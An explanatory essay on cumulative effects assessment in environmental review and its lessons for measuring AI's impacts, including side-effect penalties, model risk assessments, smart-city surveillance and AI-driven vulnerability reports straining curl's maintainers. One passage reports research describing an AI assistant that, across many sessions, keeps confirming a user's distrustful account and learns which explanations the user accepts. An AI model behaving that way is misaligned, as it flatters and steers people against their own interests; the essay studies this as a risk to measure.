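# Lessons for AI impact measurement from cumulative effects assessment

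## What cumulative effects assessment is, and what AI assessment borrowed from environmental review

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a proposed project, such as a dam, mine or motorway, would do to the environment. The law usually requires one before a government can approve the project. The practice began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 and has since spread to most of the world. *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) confirmed national laws on it in 186 countries.

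Cumulative effects assessment is the part of an environmental review that identifies cumulative effects, predicts them and judges whether they matter. *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment, gives the usual definition of a cumulative effect: a change to the environment that an action causes in combination with other past, present and future human actions.

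### A power plant on a river

Suppose a company, known in the field as the proponent, wants to build a power plant that would draw cold water from a trout river and return it warmer. The proposal goes through stages that are much the same everywhere. Screening determines whether the project needs a study, and scoping then sets which parts of the environment and which alternatives the study will cover. The remaining stages are the prediction and evaluation of effects, public participation, the decision, and follow-up once the plant is running.

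During scoping, the assessor picks the valued components, which are the things the study is meant to protect, in this case the trout. The assessor also needs a baseline, the state of the world against which to measure the effect. The obvious baseline is the river as it would be if nobody built the plant. The effect is then the difference between the summer temperatures predicted with and without the plant. This with-and-without comparison can give a different answer from comparing the river before and after construction, because the river will change anyway. Change that would happen without any of the activities under assessment, such as warming caused by a drought, is called background change.

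A study of one project can be sound and still not protect the fish, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the river reaches 17 °C in a normal summer, and the trout die out if it stays above 20 °C. The 20 °C mark is a threshold, meaning a level of total stress beyond which a valued component changes sharply (the word can also mean a legal limit). The plant adds 0.9 degrees, which takes the river to 17.9 °C, and the government approves it. Three more companies then propose identical plants. Each assessor correctly finds an increase of 0.9 degrees and calls it minor. With all four plants running, the river reaches 17 + (4 × 0.9) = 20.6 °C, and the trout die out.

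The fourth assessor might measure the river at 19.7 °C and still not raise the alarm. Ordinary impact assessment, as Nelson and Shirley describe it, tends to fold the effects of earlier actions into "context" or "existing circumstances" without tracing them to anyone, so the fourth study can treat 19.7 °C as normal for this river. This is a shifting baseline, in which each new study starts from a state already worsened by earlier damage and treats it as normal. Even an assessor who did raise the alarm could refuse only the fourth plant, although the first three caused three quarters of the heating.

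Besides the power companies, a town upstream discharges sewage into the river, farms leak fertiliser into it, and anglers take the adult fish. Warm water holds less oxygen, and bacteria that feed on sewage use up some of what remains, so heat and sewage together can harm the trout more than the sum of their separate effects. Nelson and Shirley argue that cumulative assessment reveals small and often unregulated activities, responses that are out of proportion to their causes, and who the other contributors are. This widens the choice of remedies, since the cheapest way to save the trout might be to improve the sewage works.

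### How the law defines a cumulative effect

The term first appeared in US guidelines in 1973. The Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, then wrote it into regulations that the Federal Register (1978) published on 29 November of that year. The official text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), defines a cumulative impact as the result of an action's "incremental impact" when added to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever undertakes them. Under this definition, cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions", as in the example of the four power plants. US law has narrowed in recent years, but the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" still appears in definitions elsewhere.

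Canada put the duty into a statute, the *Canadian Environmental Assessment Act* (1992), which came into force in 1995. Section 16(1) required every assessment to consider the cumulative effects likely to result from the project together with "other projects or activities that have been or will be carried out". On its face, "will be" requires more certainty about the future than "reasonably foreseeable" does. The Act let the responsible authority decide how widely to look. A 2003 amendment allowed assessors to draw on studies of possible future projects across a region. This was a step towards regional assessment, in which a government usually leads a study of all the activities affecting an area instead of one project at a time.

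The European version constrains the decision more than most impact assessment law, which requires the decision maker to consider the consequences but leaves the outcome open. Article 6(3) of the EU's Habitats Directive (*Council Directive 92/43/EEC*, 1992) applies to any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". A motorway that would not damage a marsh by itself may do so in combination with an approved housing estate nearby, and that is enough to trigger a full assessment. The authorities may then approve the project only after they have ascertained that it will not harm the integrity of the site. They can make an exception if there is an overriding public interest and no alternative, but the harm must then be compensated for.

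This text may change. In April, the Dutch farmers' organisation LTO (2026) noted that the European Commission's "stress test" of EU nature law explicitly covers Article 6. In November, the conservation group BirdLife Österreich reported in *EU-Kommission stellt Naturschutz infrage* (2026) that the Commission had put a revision of the directive into its work programme for 2027.

Nelson and Shirley found that 113 of the 186 countries with a national impact assessment law (61%) have a provision on cumulative effects. Ten treaties add obligations for 102 countries, 30 of which have no such provision in their own law. These counts are probably low because the survey left out provincial laws, laws for single industries and anything not available online.

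The provisions differ in ways that would affect the trout. Some mention future actions, so the assessor must count a fifth plant that is still being planned, but where the provision doesn't mention them, the assessor can leave that plant out. Some define "cumulative" to include interactions, such as that of heat with sewage, while others treat "synergistic" effects separately. None of the ten treaties defines "cumulative" at all. The provisions also apply at different stages. In some countries, cumulative effects help decide whether a project needs a study, which could catch small projects that would otherwise escape one. More often, they are just one of the topics a study must cover. Nelson and Shirley write of "latent" potential because they think poor implementation leaves most of it unused, so the figure of 113 is a count of legal texts and should not be read as a count of protected rivers.

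### The assessor's tasks

IAIA condenses the various national frameworks into six steps, which run from the project's own effects, through the other actions and the history of each valued component, to measures that reduce the harm. Put in terms of the decisions that cause trouble, the work on the river looks like this:

1. Choose what to protect, and decide which other activities to count and how far upstream and into the future to look.
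2. Set the baseline: the river today, the river before the first plant, or the river as it would be without the new one.
3. Separate the effect of one source from background change such as drought.
4. Divide responsibility among the sources when their effects combine.
5. Judge whether a contribution of 0.9 degrees matters.
6. Limit the total, and share out what the limit allows.
7. Decide who does all this, and check afterwards whether the predictions came true.

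IAIA's list covers the later tasks in less detail. When many contributors share a problem, IAIA advises them to manage it jointly at local and regional level, which assumes that someone has the standing to bring them together.

### Four kinds of AI impact measurement

AI has four separate practices, but nothing yet that corresponds to the whole of that list. The people who work on these practices do not share a method.

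The most technical one is about single AI agents. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't take the vase into account. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that an AI system causes but that was not part of its task. Researchers have tried to discourage side effects with a penalty. In the simplest form, the agent maximises R − λ·d(s, b), where R is the task reward, d(s, b) measures how far the actual state of the world s is from a baseline state b, and λ sets the weight on that distance. The designer has to choose b, just as the assessor on the river has to choose a baseline.

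AI developers assess a model's risk before they release it. They might test how much it would help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. They can report the result as absolute risk, which is the total risk without subtracting what others already cause, or as marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds relative to a stated baseline. That baseline might be a world without AI or one that already has competitors' models. Similarly, the fourth power plant's effect can be reported as the river's resulting temperature, 20.6 °C, or as the 0.9 °C that the plant adds.

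An impact assessment of a deployed system covers a particular use. Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees other federal agencies, requires one from any agency that wants to automate decisions. The agency fills in an electronic questionnaire, and the score determines the system's risk tier.

Finally, economists and other social scientists use statistics to look for AI's effects on society. They may compare the hiring of young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in occupations where it can do little. A study like this can detect the combined effect of every AI system in use, but it cannot separate out each developer's share. The other three practices cannot measure the total because they start from one agent, one model or one deployment.

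### What AI assessment took from environmental review

The assessment of deployed systems is the kind that borrowed explicitly from environmental review. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in 2017. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues set out a full procedure for public agencies, which they said drew directly on environmental, privacy, data protection and human rights assessments. Their leading example was the US environmental impact statement. An agency would assess a system before buying it, tell the public, take comments, give outside researchers access, and let affected people challenge the result. Reisman and colleagues wrote that the environmental statement had "by no means solved" environmental degradation, but had made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. *Dynamic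 Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also used the environmental statement as a model for the documents that accompany an AI system.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) is the closest study of the borrowing. It compares proposals for AI with established practice in other fields, and finds that in all of them an impact is the difference between what happens with a project and what would happen without it or with a different project. For example, an environmental assessor estimates the level of pollutants in a body of water and compares it with what the level would otherwise have been. Since nobody can observe the alternative, the exercise is "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor".

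Metcalf and colleagues had two warnings for AI. The first was that an impact is a stand-in for harm and can diverge from it, as when a study records a change in water quality but not the illness that follows. In environmental review, a regulator independent of the company judges the result, but in privacy and human rights assessments the organisation under study often judges itself. Their second warning was that AI assessment could also become self-judged, which they feared would happen.

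Formal independence is not always enough. The research institute Data & Society writes in its field notes, *Measuring Justice*, that the environmental statement for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline did not fully examine the effects on Inuit life and ended up as a justification for building the pipeline.

As far as the main texts show, AI assessment did not borrow the cumulative part of environmental review. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) identifies ten components common to all impact assessment, including a source of legitimacy, a time frame, a method, public consultation and redress. The effects of other people's projects are not among the ten. The questions that Metcalf and colleagues quote from the Canadian questionnaire also omit these effects. They cover only the system being assessed, including whether the stakes are high, whether the impacts are reversible, and who in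 the institution is accountable.

Later work has much the same gap. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno drew on environmental and other assessments to write criteria for a good AI assessment. Their twenty questions about an assessment's normative framework, process, methodology and engagement cover topics including intended and unintended uses, severity and stakeholders. None covers the effects of other systems on the same people. This is not a survey of every law in force, and one may well require assessors to consider those effects. But according to Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, assessment before deployment is becoming a legal requirement in many jurisdictions. The available templates were mostly built for one system at a time.

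Adding the missing question would take more than copying the environmental version, which relies on a project having a location and a limited area of effect. The assessor of the power plant can draw a line around the catchment and list everyone inside it. A general-purpose AI model is used in many countries at once, screening job applications in one, writing software in another and giving medical advice in a third. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, noted that algorithmic harms often affect a distant and widely spread population, and that they can arise from several layers of separately managed systems. They thought that addressing the full range of these harms went beyond what impact assessment had typically done.

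For example, suppose a hundred employers screen applicants with tools built on the same model, and the model marks down people with a gap in their employment. Each employer can truthfully report that its tool turned away a few applicants who had other places to apply. But the same applicants are marked down at all hundred employers, and no employer's assessment includes that because each covers only its own hiring.

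## Choosing what to protect and which other activities to count

The hundred employers each started from their own tool instead of from the applicants, and an environmental assessor faces the same choice at the start of a study. A project-centred assessor asks how the new power plant might affect the trout, and finds that it would warm the river by 0.9 degrees. A component-centred assessor starts with the trout and asks how everything together is affecting them, and so considers the existing plants, the sewage, the fertiliser and the anglers before the new plant. With three plants already running and the river at 19.7 °C, the trout can stand only another 0.3 degrees, a third of what the new plant would add.

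The Canadian government recommends the component-centred question. Its most detailed advice is in *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018), written for an Act that Parliament has since replaced. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) keeps the same overall approach under the new law, although the agency says it is updating its guidance.

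Even in this approach, the proposed project determines which components the assessor studies. The assessor starts with those that the project will still affect after mitigation, however slightly. If the power plant doesn't affect the river's otters, the assessor leaves them out, even if other activities on the river are killing them. The 2023 framework adds components that especially worry the public or Indigenous communities, and those for which the prediction relies heavily on uncertain mitigation. Choosing components this way is reasonable for a decision about one permit, but a component can decline for years without being included in any study.

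The way an assessor defines a component can also hide a harm. In one of the Government of Canada's examples, a project takes a small part of a region's deer habitat. The deer have plenty left, so the assessor can reasonably drop them from the cumulative study. But Indigenous hunters may depend on that particular place at a particular time of year, and the assessor should then keep deer hunting as a component. The choice of indicator matters in the same way. A bird's local habitat may be intact while its numbers fall because it is losing habitat in another country. An assessor who measures only local habitat will drop the bird from the study, even though counting birds would have shown the decline.

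### Boundaries in space and time

The government's main example of setting a spatial boundary involves a caribou herd that ranges over 5,000 km². A project would destroy habitat within 3 km of its site, at the southern end of the range. In the north, companies are cutting roads and seismic lines, which are cleared strips for geological surveys. Caribou avoid crossing the strips, and predators find the animals more easily there.

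Suppose the assessor draws the boundary 3 km from the project. The study area is then about 28 km², which makes the project's effect look very large and leaves out the roads and seismic lines beyond the boundary. If the boundary is the herd's whole range, the same circle is 0.6% of the study area and the effect looks negligible. The government describes these two errors as "a large drop in a small bucket" and "a small drop in a large bucket". A boundary around all the caribou in the country would be worse still, since healthy herds elsewhere could hide the decline of this one.

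The government generally recommends using the component's range, adjusted for how far the project's effects can be detected. This doesn't solve the dilution problem, but the government also tells assessors to estimate both the total effect on the component and the project's contribution to it, so a reader who sees that the herd is close to collapse can judge whether 0.6% is small.

An assessor can also draw the boundary around a watershed, which often suits fish. A municipal or provincial border is convenient when officials collect data and manage wildlife within it, but animals cross it. The government advises against drawing the boundary around the nearby industrial projects, because the assessor may then miss something else that affects the component. A source outside the boundary can still count. If someone plans an airport just outside the caribou's range and its noise will carry into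 the range, the assessor includes the noise without moving the boundary.

The effect being studied also determines the period an assessment covers. In another of the government's examples, a new hydroelectric reservoir will raise mercury levels in fish that an Indigenous community eats. A pulp mill also put mercury into the water for 50 years before it closed 25 years ago, and the fish may still carry some of it. The study therefore covers the past 75 years. It also covers the 30 years after the flooding if mercury will take that long to fall to a safe level. The mill and the reservoir never operate at the same time, so an assessor who listed only today's industrial sites would miss their combined effect.

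### Which future projects count

Canadian assessors sort future projects by how likely they are to go ahead. The criteria for the first two classes below come from the Government of Canada's 2018 guidance. The label for the third comes from a 1999 federal guide.

| Class | Typical evidence | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | A regulator has approved at least part of it, or work on the site has begun | Must include it |
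| Reasonably foreseeable | The owner has announced it, a regulator is reviewing it, or it appears in a public development plan | Should generally include it |
| Hypothetical | There is considerable doubt that it will ever go ahead | Can usually leave it out |

The government's definitions of certain and foreseeable projects overlap. Its short definition counts a project as certain even while the owner is still obtaining permits, but its detailed criteria class a project under regulatory review as foreseeable. This inconsistency matters less because assessors should normally include both classes. The foreseeable class also includes development that the project being assessed would cause, such as housing for its workers, and anything it needs to operate, such as a railway or a power line.

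Much of this evidence depends on what other companies have chosen to make public. If a company plans a fifth power plant but tells nobody, the assessor will treat that plant as hypothetical. The company may have good commercial reasons for keeping quiet, especially since the proponent of the fourth plant is often a competitor. Where a future project is foreseeable but its details are confidential or unfinished, the government suggests using data from a similar project elsewhere. It gives the example of a gold mine, but cautions that the other mine may have different geology and handle its waste differently.

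In the 1990s, Cardinal River Coals proposed the Cheviot mine, an open-pit coal project near Jasper National Park in Alberta. Logging and other mines were likely in the same area, but the company had no power to make the other firms hand over their plans. A joint federal and provincial panel recommended approval in 1997. In 1999, the Federal Court found that the panel had failed in its duty to obtain the available information about those activities. Unlike the company, the panel could summon witnesses and demand documents. A duty to find out about other people's plans is much more useful when it falls on a body with those powers.

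### Scenarios instead of one "most likely" future

An assessor who knows everyone's plans can still be misled by deciding one project at a time which ones to count. Suppose the assessor is studying the first power plant on the river and knows of five other companies that might build identical ones. Each has a 40% chance of going ahead, independently of the others. The river starts at 17 °C, and the trout die out above 20 °C.

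| Other plants built | Chance (rounded) | River temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 17.9 °C |
| 1 | 26% | 18.8 °C |
| 2 | 35% | 19.7 °C |
| 3 | 23% | 20.6 °C |
| 4 | 8% | 21.5 °C |
| 5 | 1% | 22.4 °C |

Each of the five plants probably won't be built, so an assessor who considers them separately leaves them all out and predicts 17.9 °C. An assessor who uses the most likely number of plants, two, predicts 19.7 °C. Both report that the trout will survive, but there is a 32% chance that three or more plants get built and the trout die out. That figure assumes the plants are independent of each other, and it is probably too low, because a rise in the price of electricity would encourage all five companies at once.

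The assessor can instead consider several futures, say one with no further plants, one with two and one with five, and ask what would happen to the trout in each. Scenarios also reduce some of the difficulty caused by secrecy, because the assessor needs to know only roughly how much building the river could attract, not which company will build, and can fill in the details from a typical plant. In *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, the legal scholar Christofi (2023) cites a description of the purpose of scenarios as "to explore the future rather than to foresee it", and notes that they suit the strategic assessments that European authorities carry out for whole plans and programmes, where detailed data are often missing.

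Whoever writes the scenarios can choose mild ones, and a proponent has a reason to do so. The Government of Canada considers scenarios most useful where regional data exist, for example from a regional assessment. In that case, a public authority could write one set for every proponent to use.

### How US law has narrowed

The United States, which wrote the best-known definition of a cumulative effect, has largely stopped requiring federal agencies to study such effects. In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw the government-wide regulations that contained the definition. Each agency now relies on its own procedures and on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

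On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned a proposed railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The parties disputed whether the railway's environmental statement also had to examine the extra oil drilling at one end and the refining at the other. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to analyse separate projects outside its regulatory authority. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of a statement. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters 2026) explains that the railway's own effects still count, including those that occur later or farther away.

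The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines, then went further and announced the end of its cumulative analyses. Anchondo and Farah (2026) reported in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* that the announcement came in an order of 18 June 2026 approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the Act did not require such analyses and that the commission would no longer "waste valuable staff and applicant time and money" on them. Waters points out that this was FERC's own administrative decision, not part of the Court's judgment, so it does not bind other agencies.

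Congress may go further still. In mid-November it was considering the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to *Ezra Klein is Wrong about the Permitting Bill* (Dillen, 2026), an article for the campaign group Earthjustice, which opposes the bill. Another critic writes in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026) that the bill would exempt more projects from review, let state or tribal reviews replace federal ones, and set enforceable deadlines.

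The case for narrowing the assessment rests partly on cost. In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, Bagley (2026) found strong evidence that federal permitting makes it substantially harder to build infrastructure, including the wind farms and transmission lines that the climate transition needs. He also found that existing studies can't reliably estimate the size of this burden. He thinks most of it comes from the measures that agencies and developers take to protect themselves against lawsuits. His evidence covers the whole permitting system, so it doesn't show how much cumulative effects assessment costs. If he is right about lawsuits, changing the rules on who can sue might save more than removing the cumulative effects chapter from impact statements.

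The other argument for leaving out an activity is that the agency has no control over it. This has some merit, particularly where the agency could do nothing with the findings. An agency that licenses railways, for example, cannot refuse permission for a refinery, so it may have little reason to spend months studying one. But a regulator with no power over the first three plants on the river can still refuse the fourth, or require it to install a cooling tower, and needs to know the river's temperature to decide. Where a remedy is beyond the proponent's control, Canada's Impact Assessment Agency requires the proponent to identify who has the authority to act and summarise any commitments they have made.

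Waters adds that removing an analysis does not show that a pollutant is absent. But it does change the information decision-makers have. In *NEPA is an environmental protection law*, the legal scholar Biber (2026) argues that the Act should not be treated as mere procedure, because procedure shapes substantive outcomes.

### AI: starting from the person

AI developers could also use the argument about control. A developer cannot change a competitor's model, and usually has even less information about it than a mining company has about a neighbouring mine. The argument is hard to answer when an assessment centres on the model, but it is weaker when the assessment starts from the people affected, because the developer can still adjust its own contribution to their situation.

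Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give a reason to start there in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, arguing that harm can build up over many exchanges that are each acceptable. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same account and learn which explanations the user accepts, making it harder for the user to consider others. A tester who samples individual replies would pass every one. Li, Jiang and Liu call this blind spot "trajectory neglect". It resembles approving four power plants separately because each adds only 0.9 degrees.

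The evidence that this happens is thin so far, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they present the mechanisms as something to test. Of the studies they cite, one found that three weeks of repeated interaction with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. Another followed chatbot users for four weeks and found no significant effect from the assigned type of chatbot or conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have been doing worse to begin with. A third found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness, a benefit that an assessment centred on the person would also have to count.

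Li and colleagues also answer the objection that studies of long-term use are expensive and could delay useful products. They would require evidence in proportion to a tool's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less than a persistent personal adviser. They also raise a harder problem, which is that detecting a harmful pattern can require a sensitive record of someone's conversations. The problem is worse if the person uses one company's assistant at work and another's at home, because neither company can see the whole pattern and most people would not want either company to see it.

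### AI: starting from the city

Christofi applies the same idea to the several systems that make up a "smart city", which is rarely planned as a single system. One study she cites counted 321 separate initiatives in Amsterdam, with no central strategy from the municipality. She treats residents' fundamental rights as the valued components and each project as a source of pressure on them.

Christofi's main example is privacy. A city puts smart cameras in busy squares to count passers-by and detect unusual events. It then adds sensors in parks to see how people exercise and on buses to measure crowding. Noise meters on street lights dim the lights or display a message when people are loud at night. European human rights law allows a restriction on privacy if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and each of these projects might pass that test with suitable safeguards. But the test compares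 one project's intrusion with that project's benefits. Someone who walks through the square, takes the bus and crosses the park is observed for most of the journey, and she argues that the combined restriction could be disproportionate even though no single one is.

The same can happen with public services. An employment agency may use software to predict who is likely to find work, and benefits offices may use other software to look for fraud. If these tools all disadvantage, for example, people with an immigrant background, one family may face the same bias at every office. An assessment of the fraud software alone would find only part of the bias that family faces.

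European data protection law already requires an impact assessment for many of these projects. When Christofi wrote, neither the law nor the regulators' guidance explicitly required assessors to consider interactions with other projects. Nobody had to publish the results either, so an assessor who wanted to add up the effects would not have the earlier assessments to work from. Courts are unlikely to fill the gap. In a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal declined to consider "hypothetical scenarios which may arise in the future".

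Christofi proposes that the municipality carry out a strategic assessment of all the projects together, with input from other public bodies and residents. Amsterdam has taken a first step by requiring anyone who collects data with a device in a public space to report the device to a register. Her argument is legal, and she does not measure any loss of privacy. She acknowledges that nobody knows whether residents avoid monitored places or behave differently in them. This would be hard to find out without a list of the sensors, which is a reason for the register.

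### The maintainers of curl

The effect of AI on people who maintain open-source software is easier to count. curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, has many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), lists seven people on the security team, including himself. When somebody reports a possible vulnerability, the team has to work out whether it is real, how serious it is and how to fix it.

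For a while, the problem with AI reports to curl was that they were false. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, partly to discourage false ones. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg says false reports have practically disappeared since the spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all produced with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate. The problem now is the number of reports. In May, Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 describes several days with about ten new reports each.

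The valued component here is the maintainers' ability to handle security reports and still develop curl. Code quality would be a poor substitute because it may be improving, and so would the accuracy of the reports, because an accurate report can take longer to handle than a false one.

Nobody has published a figure for the team's capacity, but it can be roughly estimated. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each report takes "hours to days". If a report takes four hours, near the low end of that range, one report a day takes about 34 minutes from each of the seven team members, and ten a day take nearly six hours from each, before anyone writes new code. This is consistent with Stenberg's own descriptions. In May, at a little over one report a day, he already called the pressure unprecedented. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he wrote that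 the key maintainers were "brought to the brink of what we can muster".

That post announced that, from 26 October, curl would ask people to report minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. The project had considered dismissing all minor ones, but if it refused to issue a CVE (an official number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for a genuine flaw, somebody else could issue one on appeal. curl also lowered the limit on code changes awaiting review to two per contributor. According to Stenberg's email of 14 November 2026, 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. The team was still improving the software but found it hard to make room for that work.

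The security company Aisle used its AI tools on curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg has only praise for the collaboration. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and sent 22 issues. The team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026. Curl had also asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs at once on 5 November.

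*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 pointed to a real problem. Three others were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Project-centred assessments of Anthropic's scanner and Aisle's tools would probably both be favourable. Each would be accurate about the tools it covered but would omit the other company's reports.

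The boundary should therefore go around the curl team and take in everything that uses its members' time, including reports from every company and individual, whichever model they used, and AI-written code changes. One company's programme is too narrow a boundary, and all open-source software is too wide because thousands of projects that hardly anyone scans would bring down the average. Stenberg lists more than twenty other projects with a similar overload, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, and each would need its own boundary.

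Future reports can be sorted much as Canadian assessors sort future mines. Further scans by Anthropic are close to certain as long as curl stays in the programme, though Stenberg has said it may reconsider taking part because the findings are so minor. Similar scans by other companies are reasonably foreseeable. Nobody knows how much better the tools will get. Stenberg's slides give three possibilities, 10%, 100% and 1000%, which are in effect scenarios. He expects the wave of reports to slow down eventually. A plan that assumed only the most likely scenario could leave the team badly short of people.

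An assessor could not get the total from the senders' side. curl's maintainers can count the reports that arrive, but they often cannot tell which model produced them. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model its scanner uses or how often it rescans. An AI developer may be able to see that customers are using its model to search for flaws in curl, but it cannot see which results they send or what its competitors' customers are doing. Some customers run the same tools and send duplicate reports of the same flaw. No one knows how many findings people have generated but not yet submitted.

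An AI developer can behave better without all of these data. For example, it could ask the maintainers how many reports from all sources they can handle that month before it sends its own. When 45 reports from Anthropic arrived together, Stenberg entered them into curl's public tracker over several days to soften the impact on his team.

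## Setting the baseline for an environmental assessment

After deciding what to protect and whose activities to count, the assessor must choose a baseline to measure the effect against. The same mine can look four times as harmful under one baseline as under another. In an invented example, a region had 100 units of caribou habitat in 1980 and has 60 today, and a company proposes a mine there. In ten years, the region will have 50 units without the mine and 47 with it.

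| Baseline | Question it helps answer | Who tends to prefer it | Loss by year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, before most development | How much have the caribou lost altogether? | Indigenous governments, conservation groups | 100 − 47 = 53 |
| Today | How will the region differ from what people see now? | Agencies and companies renewing a licence | 60 − 47 = 13 |
| Year ten without the mine | What difference will the mine make? | Assessment specialists, and proponents in declining regions | 50 − 47 = 3 |

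An assessor who compares the region before and after the mine finds a loss of 13 units, but wrongly blames the mine for 10 units that would disappear anyway. Comparing the region with and without the mine gives 3 units, which is the right figure for the mine's own effect. Neither comparison includes the 40 units the region lost before anyone proposed the mine. With those included, the caribou will have lost more than half of their 1980 habitat by year ten.

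Which comparison a proponent prefers depends on whether the region is declining or recovering. The with-and-without comparison gives the smaller estimate of harm in a declining region and the larger one in a recovering region. The Government of Canada describes a forest that managers are restoring after decades of logging, where a new project would delay its recovery. Using invented numbers, suppose habitat would rise from 60 units to 70 without the project, but only to 64 with it. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 4 units, although the forest would have 6 fewer units than it would without the project.

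Nobody can observe the future without the project, so the proponent has room to shape the forecast of it. Suppose the mining company argues that loggers would have cleared two of the three units the mine would clear. The forecast without the mine drops from 50 units to 48, and the mine's estimated effect shrinks from 3 units to 1. The company may be right, but it also benefits from the lower estimate.

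Other companies' plans cause a similar problem. Suppose that without the mine the region will lose 10 units, 4 to fire and 6 to two other proposed mines. If each of the three companies includes the other two mines in its forecast, each reports only the 3 units its own mine will take, and no report includes the total of 9 for the three mines together. An assessor can fix this by adding a forecast in which none of the three mines goes ahead.

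### The shifting baseline

The idea of a shifting baseline comes from *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Pauly, 1995), which argues that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Stocks shrink during those careers, the next generation starts from the smaller stocks, and nobody notices the whole decline. Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously as data. In one of his examples, a fisherman in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets. Someone who knew only recent surveys would not guess that tuna had once been common enough there to be a nuisance.

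Environmental assessment can produce the same forgetting in much less than a generation, as with the fourth power plant on the trout river. Suppose companies build ten mines in the region one after another, each mine removes 5% of the remaining habitat, and nothing else changes. After ten mines, the region's habitat has fallen from 60 units to 60 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 36.

| Mine | Habitat before | Habitat after | Loss the company reports | Loss since 1980 |
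|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.0 | 57.0 | 5% | 43% |
| 5th | 48.9 | 46.4 | 5% | 54% |
| 10th | 37.8 | 35.9 | 5% | 64% |

Every company truthfully reports a loss of 5%. In units, the reported losses shrink from 3.0 for the first mine to 1.9 for the tenth, because less habitat is left to take. Together the mines remove 24 units, or 40% of the habitat that existed before the first one. A with-and-without comparison also gives 5% each time, because nothing but the mines is changing the habitat. Only the last column, which keeps the baseline at 1980, shows the cumulative decline.

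*Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Noble, 2010) describes a similar case in southwest Saskatchewan, in an area of about 1,940 km² with many rare and endangered environmental features. Gas companies began developing the area in the early 1950s, and it now has roughly 1,500 wells and more than 3,000 km of roads and trails. Only five proposals went through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the effects were not significant, and none discussed cumulative effects. A fixed baseline would have solved only part of this problem, because most of the development never received a full assessment.

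### Choosing a date in the past

A fixed baseline requires a date, and there is rarely an obvious one. In its 2018 guidance, the Government of Canada uses "baseline" to mean present-day conditions, but also expects assessors to describe how each valued component reached its present state. Its suggested starting points include the first effects on the component, a change in land use such as the arrival of mechanised logging, and a time when the component was less disturbed. The description can be a narrative, a series of snapshots or a "pre-industrial case".

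Monitoring records often begin after the damage has started. In one of the government's examples, a migratory bird had 10,000 km² of habitat 50 years ago and has 1,000 km² now, but good monitoring covers only the last 25 years. The government allows the assessor either to start from the later date or to fill the gap with modelling and substitute data. Starting later makes each figure easier to defend, but it could hide much of the 90% loss. A rough estimate for the earlier date, with its uncertainty clearly stated, would be more useful to decision-makers.

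Indigenous communities can supply some of the missing history. Studies of traditional land use commonly cover the lifetimes of the people interviewed, and some reach back to the time before industrial development. Pauly similarly wanted fisheries scientists to use anecdotes as evidence of past conditions.

Wildlife populations also rise and fall naturally. A baseline from a peak year makes later damage look worse than it was, and one from a low year makes it look milder. An average over a full cycle is safer than any single year.

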